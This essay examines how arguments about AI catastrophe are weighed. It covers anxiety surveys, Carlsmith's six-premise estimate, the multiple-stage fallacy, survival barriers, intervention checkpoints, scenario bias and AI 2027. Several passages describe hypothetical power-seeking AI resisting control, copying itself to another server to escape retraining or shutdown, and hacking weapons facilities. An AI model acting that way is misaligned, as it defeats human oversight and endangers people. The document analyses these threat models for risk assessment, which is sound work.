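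Therapists may not have a settled view of the danger either. Coleman quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, as saying she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her clinical career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, uses the term "techistential dread" for the disorientation of wondering whether a new advance will help people or hurt them. Experts share that uncertainty, so it would be odd to treat it as a distortion.

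### What the questionnaires measure

Some figures on AI anxiety are much weaker evidence than they look. For example, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023 and reported in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that 96% feared death in the context of rapid advances in AI.

This figure comes from a general questionnaire on existential anxiety, with the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" added before each of its 13 yes-or-no statements. Two of the statements are about death: "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and one saying that the person is prepared for death and so is not anxious about it. The other 11 are about fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. None of the 13 mentions AI killing anyone.

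A person who has always been afraid of dying could say yes to the first statement with or without the opening words. Since nobody answered the original version for comparison, the survey can't show what those words added. For many participants it was probably not much, because 143 of the 300 said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. The researchers counted 288 people as anxious about death, so at least 131 of those 143 must have been among them. (The paper's text and tables also disagree in places, including on how many participants had jobs.)

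For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) asked 1,151 adults in Turkey questions about technology, using nine scales, one of which covered fear that machines would revolt against humans. People who used AI were slightly more anxious about it than people who did not, so familiarity doesn't always reduce anxiety.

In Uğur and Dursun's survey, the strongest predictors of general AI anxiety were "technoparanoia", meaning anxiety about surveillance, control or misuse, and a sense that society is overlooking AI's risks. They conclude that AI anxiety depends more on psychological dispositions and experience with technology than on demographics. But a person might think society is overlooking AI's risks because society really is overlooking them. And the word "technoparanoia" makes the fear sound excessive before anyone has checked how much surveillance or misuse there is.

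Neither survey measured trait anxiety (a person's general tendency to be anxious) or included a question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so neither can show whether anxious people give higher estimates. A study that measured both in the same people could, but even a strong correlation wouldn't show whose estimates were more accurate.

### Do raters agree on what is distorted?

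Critics who call a warning catastrophizing are doing informally what psychologists do when they label thoughts as cognitive distortions, the habitual errors of thinking that CBT tries to correct. Researchers have measured how often trained raters agree on these labels, usually with a statistic called *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

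If two raters agree on 80% of texts and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

For *Deep learning for language understanding of mental health concepts* (2018), two psychological therapists labeled 50 posts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 for thinking errors and 0.9 or more for the emotions and situations in the same posts. They typically agreed on three or four errors in a post, and one of them might see one or two more.

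*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) found much less agreement. Three psychology experts read 101 texts, each with one set of labels from human annotators and another from OpenAI's GPT-4, and said which labels they agreed with. Kappa was only 0.20. One expert rejected both sets of labels in 45% of cases, while the other two did so in 5% and 9%. These cases were unusually hard, because the researchers picked only texts on which the two sets of labels differed. But on a broader sample from the same collection, the original human annotators agreed just 33.7% of the time, with no correction for chance.

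Low agreement between raters seems to be common when they label cognitive distortions. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that researchers consistently reported it, particularly when the raters lacked expertise. But catastrophizing may be one of the easier distortions to spot. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), raters reached a kappa of 0.73 overall and 0.80 for catastrophizing, which tends to have explicit wording. Kappa was 0.62 for "should" statements, where raters have to infer more.

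Raters can agree quite well that a thought *sounds* catastrophizing, but their agreement doesn't show that the thought overrates a danger. Sage and colleagues give a typical example: "I let them down, so they'll never trust me again". A rater can label that sentence catastrophizing without knowing what the speaker did. If the speaker gambled away their friends' savings, the prediction may be fair.

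Sharma and colleagues note a similar problem in their own material. Many of the texts described events and feelings without stating a thought, and a therapist would normally have asked more questions before naming a distortion. In one, a young woman in Bangladesh wrote that her husband had abused her for four years. The human annotators labeled it overgeneralization, and GPT-4 labeled it emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. A therapist would need to find out how much danger she was in before calling any of her fears excessive.

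## Does a long chain of "ifs" make an argument weak?

A long chain of "ifs" makes an argument weak only if the steps are doubtful. Critics of AI warnings are right that an outcome that requires many things to happen can't be likelier than the least likely of them. But a flight from London to New York also requires the crew to turn up, the engines to start, and thousands of parts to keep working for seven hours. Nearly every such flight arrives, because each step is close to certain once the earlier ones have gone well.

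### What each further step does

A *conjunctive* argument needs every step to hold. With three steps, the probability that they all hold is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

None of these factors can exceed 1, so an extra step that the conclusion depends on can lower the total but never raise it. People often overlook this when a story is detailed, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

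Take the student who feared failing an exam and ended up imagining herself back with her parents. Suppose she has a 30% chance of failing. If she fails, she has a 20% chance of leaving her course. If she leaves, she has a 30% chance of not finding a decent job, then a 40% chance of being unable to pay her rent, and then a 50% chance of moving home. The whole chain has a probability of 0.36%, or about 1 in 280, though she could also end up at home for other reasons. If she thinks this whole chain is as likely as failing the exam, she overestimates its probability by a factor of more than 80.

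The catastrophizing interview makes that mistake easy, because each answer becomes the assumption behind the next question. Confidence in the whole story should fall with each added step, unless the writer can explain why that step is almost sure to follow.

Readers often can't check the combined probability of a chain of "ifs" in writing about AI, because they aren't given probabilities to multiply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk typically convey uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios rather than explicit probabilities.

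### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith gave probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith argues that such a system could have a reason to seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with most goals.

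His argument has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that would not, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
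| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains at almost every step why the chain might stop there. Companies might not need systems that plan, because collections of narrow, specialized ones could do the work. Smaller incidents would probably serve as warnings before any system did $1 trillion in damage (roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas). People might regain control even after that. The student in the interview never has to look for reasons the chain might stop.

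The total is very sensitive to small changes. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Adding ten points to each of the original figures, with the last capped at 99%, would be enough:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.99 = 12.5%

Subtracting ten percentage points from each premise's probability gives 1.6%. Hardly anyone could confidently choose between 40% and 50% for a premise like the one about deployment, yet changes of that size can change the answer by a factor of nearly eight. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. His high-end figures gave about 40%.

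New evidence can also remove steps from the calculation. Someone who now considers it settled that companies can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so would get about 10% by multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures. But those figures may need to change too. When Carlsmith gave 40% to the premise about building and deploying unsafe systems, he took into account that researchers might have 50 years to make progress. If the systems arrive decades sooner than that, researchers will have had much less time.

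Other people have put their own numbers into the same argument. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He then decided he had underestimated the probability of the premise about $1 trillion in damage and raised his estimate to about 4%.

Carlsmith put a shorter version of his argument in an appendix. It has three premises: that people can build such systems, that unsafe ones are much easier to build than safe ones but still attractive to deploy, and that the unsafe ones then disempower humanity catastrophically. Carlsmith gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave them 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which multiply to about 77%.

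Carlsmith got 5% and Soares got 77% using the same three steps, so the difference comes from their disagreement about AI, not from the number of steps. Carlsmith's own answer also changed little when he cut his premises from six to three, because he adjusted the probabilities to fit. For example, he lowered one from 40% to 35% because the shorter version no longer assumed strong incentives to build the systems.

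### The multiple-stage fallacy

People can also use a long chain to make a likely event look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each one, which made the nomination about 2% likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about extinction, criticized this forecast during the 2016 primaries. He called the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. By then, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied a 74% chance.

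Trump's nomination doesn't by itself show that 2% was a bad estimate, since events that a perfect forecaster gives a 2% chance still happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, although other campaign news may explain some of it. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver imagined the later stages without updating his view of Trump to match. He argues that even people who know they should update tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

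The problem gets worse when people are reluctant to give high probabilities. If an event is 90% likely and someone splits it into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99%. A cautious person who gives each stage 90% will conclude the event is 35% likely. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this. Someone who wants to be skeptical can also keep adding stages to lower the estimate.

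The calculation also comes out too low if some of the listed stages aren't necessary. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but Carlsmith acknowledges that it affects his own estimate. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two.

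Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he wrote the report. To check for it, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of humanity being fine instead of doomed. These versions agreed with the original, but the check was weak because he had made them consistent on purpose and was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### In defense of multiplying

Yudkowsky's harshest example of the fallacy was a calculation by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman replied that his probabilities did take the earlier stages into account, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far likelier than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of the method and learn whether it had been useful before anyone called it a fallacy.

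A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, commented that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Another reader complained that the name confuses breaking an event into stages with making mistakes while doing so. That complaint seems right, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. If the answer is wrong, either the probabilities are wrong or some of the stages weren't necessary.

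Getting the probabilities right is hard, though. One commenter pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storing a person would go well. If it did go well, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large, successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for reviving people. Kaufman would have had to think this way about some 30 events.

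But skipping the stages isn't obviously safer. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how much must happen for its conclusion to be true. A person who says "20%" without breaking the event down may have forgotten a step.

### When steps succeed or fail together

Ten independent stages that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, and nobody knows which one we live in. In one kind, each stage has a 98% chance of success, and in the other, 62%. Anyone asked about a single stage should still say 80%, because that is the average. But the chance that all ten succeed is much higher:

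(0.98¹⁰ + 0.62¹⁰) / 2 = (0.817 + 0.008) / 2 = 41%

Whether the early stages succeed is evidence about which world we are in. Before any stage has happened, the first has an 80% chance of succeeding. If it does, the chance for the second is 84%, and if the first nine succeed, the chance for the tenth is 97%. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives the correct answer, 41%. Using 80% for every stage ignores the evidence from earlier successes.

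Some of the steps toward an AI catastrophe could share a cause in this way. If it is very hard to give AI systems the right aims, companies are more likely to deploy dangerous systems by mistake, and people are less likely to be able to fix them afterward. Fierce competition would also make several steps more likely at once.

However, one step can also make the next *less* likely. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Damage of $1 trillion might frighten governments into acting while they still could. A critic who argues that Carlsmith's 5% is too low because the steps are correlated therefore has to say which steps are correlated, and in which direction.

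### Many routes to one outcome

A *disjunctive* argument succeeds if any one of several routes to its conclusion works. Some people who warn about AI argue this way, saying that catastrophe could come from terrorists misusing AI, systems with the wrong aims, or reckless competition. Each extra route can raise the total probability of catastrophe, so a long disjunctive argument may be stronger than a short one.

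Counting many routes to catastrophe can also exaggerate the risk if the routes overlap. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if the routes overlap completely, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance is still only 5%. For example, AI attacks on banks, power stations and weapons systems overlap a great deal if all three depend on the AI being able to break through good computer security.

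Small errors in each probability also add up when there are many possible routes to catastrophe. People who are reluctant to give very low figures might say 5% for each route when the evidence supports only 0.5%. With ten independent routes, that raises the total from about 5% to about 40%. The same reluctance to give extreme figures that makes a long chain of steps look too unlikely can therefore make a long list of dangers look too threatening.

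### What survival depends on

Carlsmith asks whether everything needed for catastrophe will happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this framing may bias people toward low estimates. The reviewer would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), take a similar approach. They start with a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either claim is false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen, each with its own difficulty:

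- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. But the field has been advancing quickly, with a great deal of money and talent behind it.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. But every country and company would have to give up the benefits, and each would worry that others were cheating.
- **Alignment:** Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. But they may compete with us for resources, and they may resist our attempts to control them.
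- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But the more powerful the systems become, the more reliable the safety measures have to be.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each barrier holds if the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of holding, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk rises to about 66% if each has only a 10% chance of holding, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

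Cappelen and colleagues consider the most optimistic of these estimates unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. They show that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance has to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of saving humanity in the remaining cases to keep the risk from exceeding 5%.

This 5% isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's because it covers a few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and its definition of destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

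Asking about survival doesn't avoid the multiple-stage fallacy either, because destruction still requires every barrier to fail. An optimist could halve the 6.25% risk by adding a fifth barrier with a 50% chance of holding. But the barriers may fail together, which would raise the risk. Someone who gives equal weight to the optimist's 90% for every barrier and the pessimist's 10% would give each barrier a 50% chance of holding. Treating the barriers as independent would then put the risk of destruction at 6.25%, but it should be the average of the optimist's 0.01% and the pessimist's 66%, or about 33%.

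A barrier that works can weaken another. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further development, as they might have after such a disaster. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Adding a safeguard therefore doesn't always reduce the risk by as much as its success rate suggests.

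Cappelen and colleagues also think their approach shifts the burden of proof to skeptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticizing stories of destruction. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on the paper, describes this as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. Starting there can expose gaps in a reassuring argument, but the assumption isn't evidence, and a 6% chance of destruction is the same forecast as a 94% chance of survival.

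### Could people stop it along the way?

A common reply to AI warnings is that people would have many chances to step in. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and collect several versions of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and others argued that an AI would depend on humans for energy and computer chips until the economy was fully automated, and that people could reconsider at many points before then. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was saying that AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.)

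Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument with five checkpoints. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give it control over the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it use weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. According to the argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each checkpoint.

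People who have a chance to intervene may not take it. If they had an independent 50% chance of stopping the danger at each of the five checkpoints, it would get past all of them only about 3% of the time. But a company that builds a superintelligence because it fears losing to a competitor may hand over control of its operations for the same reason. As with the barriers, failure at one checkpoint makes failure at the next more likely.

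Some of the checkpoints may not be necessary steps. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities without anyone's permission, and copy itself widely before people tried to shut it down. This reply depends heavily on their definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. It is much less convincing for a system that is brilliant at hacking but poor at persuading people, or one that needs a particular data center to run.

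Swoboda and colleagues find the decision not to build a superintelligence more promising. But people would have to recognize that a system was about to become dangerous and then agree to stop. AI models have developed abilities that were hard to predict. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

One failed pause, a few months after ChatGPT came out, is weak evidence of what governments would do after a disaster. Carlsmith mentions human cloning as a technology people have largely avoided, and says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have. The checkpoints argument is right that people can change course, but to support a low estimate it needs evidence about how often they would do so under competitive pressure and without clear warning.

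### Examining the links

More recently, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the chain into steps without assigning numbers to them. In their sequence, a dangerous process involving AI begins, has serious effects in the world and spreads. People fail to stop it, it becomes a catastrophe for civilization, and recovery fails too. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't support the whole sequence.

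The AI break-ins of 2026 give us some evidence about whether people can contain AI agents, but very little about whether humanity could recover from a global catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Someone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why they would all fail to adapt.

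Refuting that argument wouldn't rule out every existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe another sequence in which people gradually hand important decisions to AI systems, lose much of their influence, and eventually have no realistic way to get it back. Nobody has to die for this to happen. Blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from one sequence, but other sequences may not contain that step.

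The length of a chain of "ifs" therefore shows very little about whether an AI warning is sound. The conclusion can't be more likely than its least likely necessary step, but counting the steps doesn't show how likely that step is. The count also depends on how the argument is written, and Carlsmith has written his with six steps and with three. A critic should instead name a step that is unlikely even if the earlier ones happen, and explain why the catastrophe couldn't happen without it.

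## Do detailed scenarios make a catastrophe seem likelier than it is?

A detailed scenario tends to make the catastrophe it describes seem more likely than the evidence supports. Too little detail can cause the opposite error, because people underestimate dangers that nobody has listed for them. Psychologists have measured both errors in experts as well as students.

### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances that various events would happen in 1983. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other considered that suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983).

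Those averages can't both be right, since any year with both events is also a year with a suspension. This is the conjunction fallacy, and here the average for both events was more than three times the average for a suspension.

The results were similar for 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

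Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause changes the question people answer. People find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* Russia invaded Poland than to judge how likely it is that both will happen. The first probability is much higher, and it raises their estimate of the second.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students ranked conclusions that the police might reach about a convicted smuggler by how likely they were. When the list said he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Yet the motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defense, so it can only lower the probability. In an AI scenario, "the system copied itself to another server because it had read about plans to retrain it" is likewise more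 convincing than "the system copied itself to another server", but less likely to be true.

The two groups of forecasters in Istanbul may have had a good reason to differ. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland, and the second learned something by reading about it. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the scenario helped. Because each forecaster saw only one version, the experiment can't show which group was further from the truth.

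That defense doesn't work when people see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person, which broke the link between age and heart attack, only 29% made the error.

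A vivid outcome can seem more likely even when no new cause is given for it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, published in 1978, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the upcoming 1976 presidential election. Those who pictured Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who pictured Gerald Ford winning. Carroll proposed that people treat an event as more likely when they find it easier to imagine.

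*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) warns that discussing a remote hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. Its example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Leading researchers said publicly that new organisms might escape and cause contamination, and soon regretted it. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

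### What people leave out

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, and one for "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, while others saw one without three of the six named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they saw.

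Someone who noticed that failures were missing from the tree would have counted them under "all other problems". The table compares the share people gave that branch with the share they should have given it, based on the answers of those who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the tree | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, with starting, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
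| Students, with battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, with starting, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to missing causes as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other" and the students about 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. One reason is that missing causes don't come to mind, according to *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), which tested several explanations.

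In a second study by Fischhoff and his co-authors, leaving some causes of failure out of the tree also lowered people's estimates of the chance that the car would fail to start for *any* reason.

How an analyst draws the tree can distort estimates in other ways too. *Fault Trees*, the original 1978 paper, reports that people thought a branch mattered more when it was split in two, but that adding detail to the whole tree had only a small effect.

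Engineers have overlooked ways that real systems could fail. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core, but their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. An analyst who had written a detailed story about a fire in the cable room might have made fire seem too likely, but would also have exposed the flaw.

### Why a list changes the estimate

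Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability to an event, however people describe it. In support theory, people judge *descriptions*, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, written *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare A with its alternative B:

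judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* an event means splitting it into named ways it could happen. This usually increases its total support, because naming possibilities reminds people of ones they had forgotten or makes familiar ones more prominent.

Suppose a reader gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, which makes the estimated chance of catastrophe 1 in 10, or 10%. A writer then unpacks the catastrophe into terrorism, war and loss of control, and each seems about as well supported as the whole did before. The catastrophe's total support is now 3, and the estimate rises to 3 in 12, or 25%. If another writer unpacks "no catastrophe" so that its support also triples, to 27, the estimate falls back to 3 in 30, or 10%. The reader may have learned nothing about AI from either writer. These numbers are invented, but experiments show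 the same pattern.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians at Stanford. Half of the physicians estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses named, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered exactly the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

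The researchers then described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged one of four possible outcomes:

- dying in the hospital, 14%
- leaving the hospital but dying within a year, 26%
- living between one and ten years, 55%
- living more than ten years, 69%

Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen to the man, so the average estimates should total 100%, but they total 164%. If each is scaled down in proportion to fix this, long survival drops by the most percentage points, so the error can inflate hopeful predictions as well as gloomy ones. When medical students judged just two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, their average estimates totaled 99%.

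The wording also affected what medical students recommended for a patient described as having a fever and headache. When sinusitis was the only diagnosis mentioned, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when the text also listed more serious possibilities.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at similar levels of detail, and the same advice would help readers of AI scenarios. Someone who reads thirty pages about how AI destroys humanity and then compares them with the words "or things turn out fine" is likely to underrate the second possibility. Someone who studies Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive and then thinks briefly about "some kind of disaster" may underrate the risk of disaster.

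### Canada at 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts made the same error when they imagined political futures. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he tracked political experts' predictions for two decades. Those he called "foxes", who were open-minded, self-critical and drew on many ideas, forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big theory.

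Tetlock then tried a technique that consultants sell as a way to reduce overconfidence. He asked experts to imagine many futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including several ways Canada might break apart. Beforehand, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to Econlib (2006). Imagining each outcome had made it seem likelier without making the others seem less likely.

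Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total to 100%, and an outcome at 40% would drop to about 25%. But this would still leave too much probability on the outcomes with the most detailed stories.

The foxes were more affected than the hedgehogs, and experts more than people with a general knowledge of politics. LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and that more detail made it worse. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved toward the ones they had formed during the exercise.

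A total of 158% is a mistake whatever happened to Canada, but the evidence that the exercise made forecasts less accurate is weaker. Econlib reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, though LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. Canada's survival doesn't prove that a higher estimate was unreasonable, especially as Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for independence in 1995.

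These results are awkward for people who worry about AI. Their scenarios involve enormous change, and many of their close readers are experts who pride themselves on taking strange ideas seriously. Expertise might make these readers more easily swayed by a good story. But refusing to consider odd possibilities would be a poor solution, since the hedgehogs who did that were worse forecasters overall.

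### When scenarios help

Some scenario exercises have improved people's judgment. LeCompte describes one in which Tetlock's experts had to recall their earlier forecasts. People usually remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. Working through scenarios that started from the actual conditions of the time moved the experts' recollections partway back toward what they had predicted. But when the experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

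In the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, forecasters trained for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the training a rare exception to the rule that teaching people about their biases does little for their decisions. The scenario course taught them to consider best and worst cases, identify what might drive events, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, which the probabilities in the Canada example did not. The training improved the accuracy of forecasts about questions that were soon settled, so the benefit may not carry over to forecasts about AI in the 2030s.

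Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate a probability. One reason was that scenarios make an outcome seem likelier when it comes about through a series of likely steps, as when a plan succeeds. The same plan might be just as likely to fail, but through any of many small mishaps, none of which would make a convincing scenario by itself.

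Detailed scenarios can mislead both sides of the AI dispute. An AI's plan to take over reads smoothly from one step to the next, and so does a company's plan to test its systems, fix any problems and release them safely. In both cases, it is easy to forget the many ways the plan could go wrong.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warned about futurists' "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories." He doubted that learning about the Poland experiment would protect anyone for long, because a persuasive story doesn't normally come with a simpler version for comparison. A reader can supply that version by writing down a probability for the bare outcome before reading the story, then explaining any change afterward. Realizing that one fire could reach all five systems is a good reason to raise the estimate, but merely being able to picture the outcome isn't.

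### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its AI research during 2027 and soon has a superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down to make its systems safer, and humanity survives with a small group of people holding great power.

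AI 2027 describes its co-authors' best guess at how events might go, though they said they were very uncertain. They chose 2027 because it was roughly the year they thought most likely for the key advances. Their median dates, by which they thought the advances as likely as not to have happened, were later. Even the most likely year can be unlikely, just as seven is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time in six. The title and monthly entries make this easy to forget.

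The most thorough criticism, posted in June 2025 by a physicist who writes as "titotal", concerned the mathematical model behind the dates. The model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05, and the time for infinitely many doublings is:

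5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

A curve of this kind reaches infinity in about four years, however short the tasks are at the start. Titotal argued that there was little evidence for choosing it. This is a serious objection to the story's dates, and adding detail to the story could not answer it, because the dates came from the forecasts. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that automated research could lead to a loss of control later.

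Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. Early in 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that speed, two years of predicted progress would take about three. The grade covered only 2025, so it doesn't include the mathematical results and the break-ins by AI agents that alarmed people in 2026.

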